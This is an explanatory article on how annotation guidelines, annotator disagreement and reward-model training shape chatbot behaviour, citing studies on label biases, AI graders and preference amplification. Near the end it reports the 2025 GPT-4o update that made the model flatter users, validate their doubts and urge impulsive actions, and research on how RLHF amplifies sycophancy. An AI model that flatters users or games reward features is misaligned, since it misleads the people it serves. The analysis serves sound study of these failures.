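When annotators compare chatbot responses, their choices can favour features that have little to do with the rule. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train popular reward models. When only one of the two responses was structured, for example as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

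To find out what reward models had learned from this collection, the researchers rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared four reward models' scores with people's choices on 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Their preference for structure is less clearly a fault, because people liked structure too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs.

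A slight bias in the labels can therefore become a strong preference in the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by training on additional pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement rose for structure and flattery, where the correction went too far.

Similar features appear in other datasets. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), the feature "is structured with clear, distinct sections" was one of the strongest predictors of a preferred response in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten simple concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. In a later version of this work, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva,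 Milli and colleagues distinguish the preferences that annotators express from those that a dataset could measure, which depend on how the paired responses differ.

None of this research traces the biases to particular sentences in the guidelines. Annotators may have favoured lists because an instruction encouraged it, because an example contained a list, or because lists are easier to read.

### Can a rubric give away the verdict?

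The instructions for AI graders may also have artifacts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by clinicians. Four language models answered the questions, and a small AI grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy on new criteria was between 0.80 and 0.88, where chance is 0.50. It also beat chance on a smaller set of criteria for research reports.

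This association doesn't prove that the wording caused the verdicts. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers might fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose but pass one that requires a polite tone. A classifier could learn this pattern even if the grader judged every answer perfectly. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result.

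One test of whether a grader follows the text of a criterion reversed the criterion's meaning and kept the answer the same. A grader that followed the text should have reversed its verdict, but the grader did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In most of the other cases, it decided that the answer met neither version. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor".

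A further test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. The grader judged one answer written to meet the criterion and one written to violate it. It was right about both in 37.7% of 493 pairs and wrong about both in 17.8%. Another small language model wrote the answers and the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them by hand, but some failures may still come from flawed answers or criteria. The results also cover only one weak grader, and current graders may follow changes to a criterion more closely.

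If a grader responds to the wording more than to the answer, the rule will probably have little effect. Developers often train a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. A criterion that the grader marks as failed for every answer lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't change which answers the training favours.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Labels can also follow conventions that the written criterion omits. In the public dataset HelpSteer2, people rated chatbot responses for several qualities, including correctness and overall helpfulness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between these two ratings, so helpfulness accounts for about 88% (0.94²) of the variance in correctness. Some overlap is reasonable, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. But raters may also have marked an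 answer as correct partly because they liked it, and a model trained to predict "correctness" from these labels would mostly learn to predict helpfulness.

Rao and Callison-Burch also had AI judges apply written criteria to items that people had already rated. On HelpSteer2, three language models and a specialised classifier called Jev matched the human labels less often than a baseline that ignored the responses (60.0%). Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, reached 63.1% in one of its two configurations. The Decider's training data included HelpSteer2 labels, so it may have learned conventions missing from the criteria or seen some of the same items before.

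The language models and Jev were also stricter than people on most of the graded scales. People gave 36.3% of their ratings of essays by English learners at the top two levels, while none of these judges gave more than 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest, only as an exploratory explanation, that the human raters may have shared an unwritten idea of what to expect from a learner. They inferred the possible conventions from the judges' errors. They also wrote their own versions of the criteria, which may omit guidance that was in the raters' original instructions.

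Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, used a project's actual guidelines to instruct GPT-4o to mark and categorise disease names in medical abstracts that trained annotators had already labelled. People usually learn a project's conventions by labelling practice texts and comparing their labels with the approved ones, but GPT-4o had only the written guidelines.

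| What GPT-4o received | F1, exact name and category | F1, approximate name, any category |
|---|---|---|
| A short task description | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| The written guidelines | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Guidelines revised by an AI model after errors on sample texts | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Guidelines revised by a human expert after the same kind of analysis | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The expert's revision helped mainly with the category of a disease and the exact words to mark, since the scores in the last column hardly changed. Some remaining errors came from conventions about what counts as a disease. For example, the annotators marked "tumor" because the medical vocabulary they used lists it as a synonym of a disease term, but GPT-4o often skipped it.

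Such conventions can also change over time. The annotators had marked "adenomatous polyposis coli", which can refer to a disease or a gene. Kim and colleagues think experts relabelling the texts today would probably mark it as a gene, because current software can handle several kinds of term at once. The labels would then change without any edit to the guidelines.

Developers can look for unwritten conventions by inferring them from the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) presents an algorithm that turns a set of preference labels into a short list of written principles. A developer could compare that list with the guidelines, although a principle that fits the labels isn't necessarily the one the annotators had in mind.

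### Why a revision can do too much or too little

Replacing an example can change a model even when the rule stays the same. Suppose a developer keeps the medical rule but swaps the dizziness example for one whose approved answer is a bulleted list of possible causes. Annotators who write answers may start to use lists, and those who compare answers may start to prefer them. The reward model could exaggerate that preference, and users might then see lists in answers unrelated to medicine.

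The evidence that examples influence annotators is stronger when they write text than when they judge it. In an experiment by Parmar and colleagues, students wrote noticeably different questions after seeing examples. When Chiang and Lee varied the examples given to people marking important words, the change had no more effect than swapping near-synonyms.

Rewriting a rule can also fail, because annotators may keep an old habit. Suppose they used to choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, and a new rule tells them to ignore length. If half of them comply and choose the longer answer 50% of the time, while the other half carry on as before, longer answers still win 60% of comparisons. In the standard model of preferences, the gap between two reward scores depends on the share of comparisons *p* that the first answer wins:

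score gap = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The new rule cuts the gap from 0.85 to 0.41, which roughly halves the reward for length. But the longer answer still scores higher, so reinforcement learning will continue to favour it. To remove the incentive, the developer would have to change the habits of nearly all the annotators and deal with any old comparisons left in the training data. None of these studies followed the same annotators through a revision, so it is unclear how long such habits last.

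Research on artifacts suggests two precautions. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool of examples, so that no single pattern dominates. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people produce the training and test data. Otherwise, a model that has learned its annotators' habits will score well because the same habits appear in the test data.

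## Which labels does a rewording change when annotators disagree?

Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep the one that most annotators chose. A slight rewording then mainly affects contested items, on which annotators are almost evenly split. Suppose annotators judge whether a response is harmful, and each independently has the same chance *p* of saying yes. The chance that at least two out of three say yes is:

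chance of a "harmful" majority = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

| Chance that one annotator says "harmful" | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 45% to 55% | 43% to 57% | 41% to 59% |
| Rises from 95% to 97% | 99.3% to 99.7% | 99.88% to 99.97% |

The rise from 95% to 97% multiplies individual annotators' odds of saying "harmful" by 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the rise from 45% to 55%. But it raises the share of items that get a "harmful" majority from three annotators by less than half a percentage point, because almost all of those items already had one.

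A rewording affects contested items, but the effect is hard to see in individual labels. Suppose each annotator has a 45% chance of labelling an item "harmful" under the old wording. If two separate panels of three judged such items under that wording, their majority labels would differ on 49% of the items. If the second panel used the new wording, and its annotators had a 55% chance, the labels would differ on 51%. The effect is easier to see in the direction of the changes. If both panels used the old wording, 24% of the labels would change to "harmful" and 24% would change away from it. If the second panel used the new wording, 33% would change to "harmful" and 18% would change away from it.

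This arithmetic applies to rewordings that shift annotators' judgments slightly. Changing a rule, for example to allow the assistant to state an obvious diagnosis, can also reverse labels that every annotator agreed on.

### Error or difference of opinion?

How a developer should treat contested items depends on why annotators disagree. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, give three kinds of reason: the text's meaning is uncertain, the guidelines leave something unspecified, or the annotators behave differently. Rewriting the guidelines can directly fix only the second kind.

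Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the one view set out in the guidelines, and disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and the developer preserves the differences.

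Prescriptive annotation makes the most sense when a developer has a policy to carry out. A social media company, for example, needs a moderation model that applies its rules consistently, whatever individual annotators think of them. Detailed guidelines also let outsiders see which view the developer chose and challenge it. But no guidelines cover every case, and annotators use their own judgment for the rest.

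The case for descriptive annotation is strongest when no single answer is right for everyone. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries which found that people differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, but that people in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A developer can tell these two kinds of item apart by keeping every annotator's label instead of only the majority label. However, representing a population's views on each item can take dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and a sincere minority opinion can look the same as a mistake.

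Röttger and colleagues also tested how far instructions can reduce disagreement. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. An earlier panel of three had split two to one on every post. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects agreement for chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
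|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even on posts the researchers had chosen for being contested. The short definition didn't help. However, the researchers asked only the group with detailed guidelines to judge objectively, which may explain part of its higher agreement. The experiment measured agreement, not whether the labels were the intended ones.

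Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, provide evidence that some disagreement between annotators is more than error. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider for how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. If people differed only through error, their ratings should scatter around one value. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve to some of the ratings, then a mixture that allowed several peaks, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One peak was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster of ratings, as when people disagreed over whether "swatting" something is always forceful.

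In a smaller, exploratory test, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people compared single words to 0.41 with whole sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase.

These findings are compatible with those of Röttger and colleagues. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light, and accept that highly prescriptive instructions might control such differences but would make the task less natural. Experts don't necessarily agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement between experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

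A label may also reflect no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose a response without having an underlying preference. A 45% chance of "harmful" could therefore mean that 45% of annotators firmly hold that view or that every annotator is wavering. Asking the same annotators again with the same wording would help distinguish these cases, because those with firm views would mostly repeat their labels and those who waver would often change them.

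Developers do not always tell annotators whose standards to apply. In 2022, OpenAI asked annotators to evaluate model outputs to "ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of their community. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes this criticism and suggests that such instructions may partly explain the low agreement in much RLHF data.

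A pilot round can expose some of these gaps. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines after about 50 practice items, then had five people label each item in the main set. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper takes as a sign that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. This is weak evidence, because an ambiguous phrase usually has two plausible readings and so would split five people three to two rather than five ways.

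### What do people disagree about in chatbot responses?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, the six most common of which are in the table. A pair could have more than one cause.

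| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. But guidelines could still settle some differences in taste. For example, a developer could tell annotators to choose the shorter of two equally complete answers, which would make their labels more consistent even if their tastes stayed the same. If the samples are representative, a new rule about length could affect about 15% of all pairs in MultiPref (38% of 39%) and 11% in HelpSteer2.

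Reward models tend to treat split votes as settled, partly because a majority label records a three-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooling labels determines which interpretations the trained system can still learn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the winner, and by 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred different responses. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. A rewording that tips a close vote can therefore produce a clear reward for the new winner, and later training may amplify it.

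The researchers also trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response, meant to be wider for responses that divide people. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at identifying pairs of responses on which people strongly disagreed, while standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best version for MultiPref predicted people's preferences as accurately as a standard model. Such a model could help a developer find contested pairs without paying several people to label every pair, though it would still miss many.

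AI graders had the same problem. One picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer's guidelines call for refusal in doubtful cases, such a grader would penalise a model for following them.

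### How much do written principles leave to the annotator?

Even a clear principle leaves room for judgment when it competes with another. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Annotators may prefer different answers depending on whether they care most about being accurate, getting the user to see an expert or reducing the user's anxiety. The paper calls this room for judgment "alignment discretion".

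To measure it, they took pairs of responses from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. For each of 21 principles, GPT-4o judged which response followed it better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. Annotators have to decide which principle matters more when principles conflict, and can choose for any reason when the principles give no guidance.

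When the principles did agree, human annotators still chose the other response in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary. They borrowed the 21 principles from another project, so annotators who departed from them broke no instructions. Anthropic had largely let the HH-RLHF annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs.

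Editing the principles can shift discretion without removing it. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding a principle can settle pairs of responses on which the others gave no guidance, but can also create new conflicts. Making a principle more specific can reduce conflicts but leave more pairs without guidance. Annotators may also rank principles that the official list leaves unranked. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) observes that if annotators repeatedly choose helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness has priority in practice. Reward models can learn much of this unwritten ranking. Those trained by Buyl and colleagues ordered only 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators.

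### Using disagreement to find faults in a spec

A developer can look for conflicts before annotators encounter them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had AI models write questions that set two values against each other. One question was whether an internet company should charge less in poor areas, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. They generated more than 410,000 questions, including a varied set of over 300,000, and put them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

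For each question, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers used this scale to score all twelve answers and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. If half the models' answers scored 0 and half scored 6, the standard deviation would be 3, the maximum. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 questions, and the models diverged much more widely on over 70,000.

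To link disagreement between models to faults in the text, the researchers tested OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed public spec at the time. Three AI graders judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five answers failed on 0.7% of the questions where the models disagreed little, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. The researchers reason that if five models give very different answers, at least one should satisfy a consistent text. If all of them fail, the text may contain requirements that no single answer can meet at once.

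Other patterns point to other faults:

| Pattern | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answers differ and all fail | Principles conflict | A risky question might serve research. Answering breaches a safety rule, and refusing breaches the rule to assume good intentions. |
| The answers differ and all pass | The text is not detailed enough to rank them | Every model declines to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggest other ways to stay safe. |
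| The graders disagree about one answer | The wording has several readings | A model gives an educational example of how a bank might assess loans, without a disclaimer. |

In the loan example, OpenAI's o3 failed the answer because it contained financial advice without a disclaimer. Claude 4 Sonnet passed it because the model presented the advice as an educational example. They disagreed over the rule on regulated advice, which also covers the dizziness question. Across 5,000 answers, the three graders had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42. The researchers suggest that developers use such cases to decide where a spec needs a clearer definition, another example or an explicit exception.

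Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report finding thousands of contradictions or ambiguities, and an estimate from their figures gives a similar scale. All five OpenAI models failed on 5.1% of a sample of questions on which they disagreed strongly. At that rate, all five would fail on about 1,300 of the 26,295 questions in that group, and cases in which the graders disagreed would add more. These figures come from automated checks, so a flagged question would still need review to confirm a fault.

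Difficult questions could also cause both disagreement and failures, even if the text were consistent. On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues acknowledge that models can differ for other reasons, including their earlier training, and that their method relied heavily on Claude models as judges. Developers can therefore use disagreement to decide where to look, but it is weaker as proof that the wording is at fault.

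### Does higher agreement mean a better rule?

A developer who finds an ambiguous rule can rewrite it until everyone applies it the same way. He, Nadeem and colleagues automated this process in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five AI models whether responses from real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the responses.

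The researchers then had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under twelve reading strategies based on legal interpretation, such as following the literal words or following the rule's purpose. They selected the five rules with the most varied verdicts and trained a smaller model to rewrite them. They measured disagreement by entropy, where *p* is the share of strategies under which a response complies:

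entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when all twelve strategies lead to the same verdict, 0.41 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows averages over 5,000 new conversations for three of the rules.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
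| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Agreement rose sharply, but the rewritten rule on torture also requires less. A pancake recipe does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, so a literal reader might fail it under the original rule, while someone who considered the rule's purpose would pass it. Both would pass it under the new rule, which is an improvement if the author never meant the rule to cover recipes. But a neutral account of the slave trade would now pass too, even if the author wanted the model to condemn slavery.

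Another rewrite did the opposite and required responses to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" such treatment. This version is also fairly easy to apply, and the neutral account would fail under it. Agreement among annotators alone gives a developer no reason to choose one version over the other.

Rewriting rules to increase agreement can also make them absurd. One method, which showed a model difficult cases and asked it for a clearer rule, replaced an instruction to minimise long-term risks with a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Seven people checked the rewrites for changes in meaning. Most found no substantial change in the versions in the table, but the method that produced the rhyme rule failed the check.

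High agreement may also mean only that a rule seldom applies. A rule against giving specific medical advice was among the five most stable, with an entropy of 0.043, probably in part because most of the conversations weren't about medicine. One model can also be consistent on a rule when different models disagree about it. Qwen's verdicts on a rule about recognising a right to equality hardly changed between strategies (entropy 0.029), but the panel of five models split on that rule in more than 85% of cases. He et al. tested the rewrites only with Qwen, so other models and human annotators may still disagree about them.

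Instead of rewording a rule, a developer can tell every annotator how to interpret it. He et al. tried this with the five rules on which their panel of models disagreed most. Giving all the models the same interpretive strategy usually reduced disagreement, but the best strategy depended on the rule. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, just one of the twelve strategies resolved more disagreement than it created.

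Annotators can agree with each other and still give the wrong labels. A developer could achieve almost perfect agreement on the medical rule by replacing "definitive advice" with a ban on the words "you have". Annotators would then fail "You have orthostatic hypotension" but pass "This is certainly orthostatic hypotension", which is just as definitive. To find out whether a rewrite is better or only easier to apply, the rule's author has to decide the right labels for some contested answers in advance, then check whether the new wording moves annotators towards them.

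## How does a shift in labels become a shift in behaviour?

When a new guideline changes 10% of the labels, the trained model's answers may change much more than that or hardly at all, depending largely on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning tends to reproduce the proportions in its data, while reinforcement learning tends to exaggerate them.

### From preference rates to rewards

Suppose annotators compare health answers in two styles. Style A lists several possible causes, and style B explains the likeliest one in prose. Annotators prefer A 55% of the time under the old guidelines and 65% under the new ones. To turn such rates into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

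chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Solving for the gap gives the formula from the earlier example about length, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is A's share of wins. The gap is 0.20 under the old guidelines and 0.62 under the new ones. A reward model reaches this gap during training because each comparison that A wins widens the gap between the two scores and each one that B wins narrows it. With 65 wins for A and 35 for B, these effects balance when the model predicts a 65% chance that A wins.

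### From rewards to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the developer wants high rewards but usually subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the standard objective, which amounts to:

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the model's responses, and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best model, imagine moving a little probability from B to A. This gains the difference in reward, but it also increases the penalty once A is more common than it was at the start. At the optimum, the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when each response has the probability:

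new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

With only two styles, the odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model uses both styles equally often, the trained model uses A this often:

| Annotators prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | Almost never |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Almost always |
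| 65% | 65% | 99.8% | Almost always |

With β = 1, the model uses A as often as the annotators prefer it. With β = 0.1, it uses A 88% of the time under the old guidelines and almost always under the new ones. With β = 0.01, raising the annotators' preference for A from 55% to 65% makes no visible difference, but raising it from 45% to 55% reverses the model's behaviour.

Training usually amplifies preferences strongly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80% preference in the labels becomes a 99.9999% preference in the model's outputs. When they asked a model they had trained on preference data for stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name.

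Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the drift penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximisation, which the penalty counteracts. The second explanation fits the example better, because without the penalty the best model would always use A, however small the gap.

Amplification helps when the minority labels are mistakes. If the new guidelines call for style A and the other 35% of choices are errors, the developer wants the model to use A nearly always. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about HH-RLHF, where raters disagree 37% of the time, partly because of random noise. Amplification does harm when the 35% reflects a real difference in taste, or when a layout change shifted the labels by accident.

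### When the calculation breaks down

The example assumes that annotators prefer A at the same rate for every question, that the reward model learns this rate exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the two styles differ in nothing else that affects the reward. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so the percentages are only a guide to the direction and rough scale of the change.

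The starting model matters too. If it uses A only 1% of the time and β = 0.1, A's share after training is 7% under the old guidelines and 83% under the new ones. With β = 1, the shares are 1.2% and 1.8%. A model that never uses A can't learn it this way, because any multiple of a zero probability is zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and reports finding it in two models of the time.

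Some training methods also discard the size of the reward gap. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards by the group's average and spread (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *Rubric Dropout*, 2026). If the responses in a group differed only in style, gaps of 0.20 and 0.62 would be identical after rescaling. The change from 55% to 65% would then have no effect, but a change from 45% to 55% would still reverse the direction of training.

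### Supervised fine-tuning

Training a model to imitate examples raises the probability of each example response rather than maximising a reward. The best fit to a dataset with 65% of answers in style A is a model that uses A 65% of the time. Raising the share of A in the examples from 55% to 65% should therefore raise the model's use of A by about ten percentage points.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether models reproduce the variety in their data. They fine-tuned four small language models on answers to three large opinion surveys, then compared how often two answers to the same question matched. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio of the model's match rate to people's was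 within 10% of 1 for every model and survey.

Fine-tuning on small datasets was less reliable. One model began close to the human level of variety, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before more data lowered it again. The measure also covers only how varied the answers are, so a model that gave style A 35% of the time would score the same as one that gave it 65%. The main results therefore show that the models matched the spread of opinion, but not necessarily the opinions themselves.

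### What weakens a change?

A new rule may affect only a few examples. If only 100 comparisons involve the two styles and annotators prefer A 55% of the time, there is about a 13% chance that B wins more of them, and the reward would then favour B. Training can average out random variation over thousands of labels, as in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, but not over a handful.

Old labels also weaken the effect of new ones. The table shows the result when the developer mixes comparisons made under both guidelines and the reward model can't distinguish between them.

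| Share of comparisons made under the new guidelines | Combined preference for A | Model uses A, β = 1 | Model uses A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 10% | 56% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 100% | 65% | 65% | 99.8% |

With β = 0.1, replacing half of the labels has nearly the same effect as replacing all of them. Keeping old labels in the mix matters more when a rule is meant to reverse a preference. If annotators chose A 35% of the time before the revision and 60% after it, the new labels would have to make up more than 60% of the mix for A to win most comparisons.

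Labels that annotators get wrong have a similar effect. If a share ε of labels is flipped, then as Xu and colleagues show, the recorded preference becomes:

(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × (1 − *p*)

With 10% of labels flipped, a 65% preference appears as 62%, and the ideal model with β = 0.1 would still use A 99% of the time. Real training seems far more sensitive to flipped labels. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could reduce a model's win rate by 30%. This may be because a real reward model has to estimate preferences over many kinds of question at once, often from a few noisy labels for each.

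The third source of resistance is a competing reward. Suppose the developer also rewards brevity, which favours style B by 1.0. With β = 0.1, the new guidelines raise A's share from 0.03% to only 2.2%, and users would hardly notice. If brevity favoured B by only 0.5, the same guidelines would raise A's share from 5% to 77%. A guideline's effect therefore depends on the other rewards used in training, which annotators don't see.

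### A change in behaviour without a change in the rules

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the update had made the model follow the written rule less closely.

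OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and user approval. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

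As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer's combined score is 0.35 higher. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model flatters 3% of the time. If the primary reward's weight is cut to 60%, with the same labels and guidelines, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher and the model flatters 73% of the time.

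OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts (instructions that the model receives before a conversation) to steer the model away from sycophancy.

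The case is good evidence that behaviour can change while the rule stays the same, but weaker evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward.

### How a small bias grows

Sycophancy can come from annotators as well as from user ratings, because annotators can favour agreement too. Lambert notes that developers often wouldn't think to cover such biases in the criteria they give annotators. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias of this kind grows during training. They compare responses that agree with a user's false belief to responses that correct it.

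A reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses can come only from comparisons of one with the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap is the average of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) over these pairs, where *p* is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing response. If 55% prefer the agreeing response in each of nine pairs but only 5% do in a tenth, the average is −0.11, so correcting responses get the higher reward on average even though agreeing ones win most pairs. A guideline that makes annotators firmly reject the worst cases of flattery could offset a mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

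The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which is a simple way to optimise for reward without further training. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement received the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the rest.

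The same optimisation can therefore strengthen a fault or correct it, depending on the reward. This is a more direct test than comparing models before and after RLHF, which differ in many ways. However, Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on responses from a model instructed either to agree with the user or to correct them, and such responses may be more clear-cut than ordinary ones.

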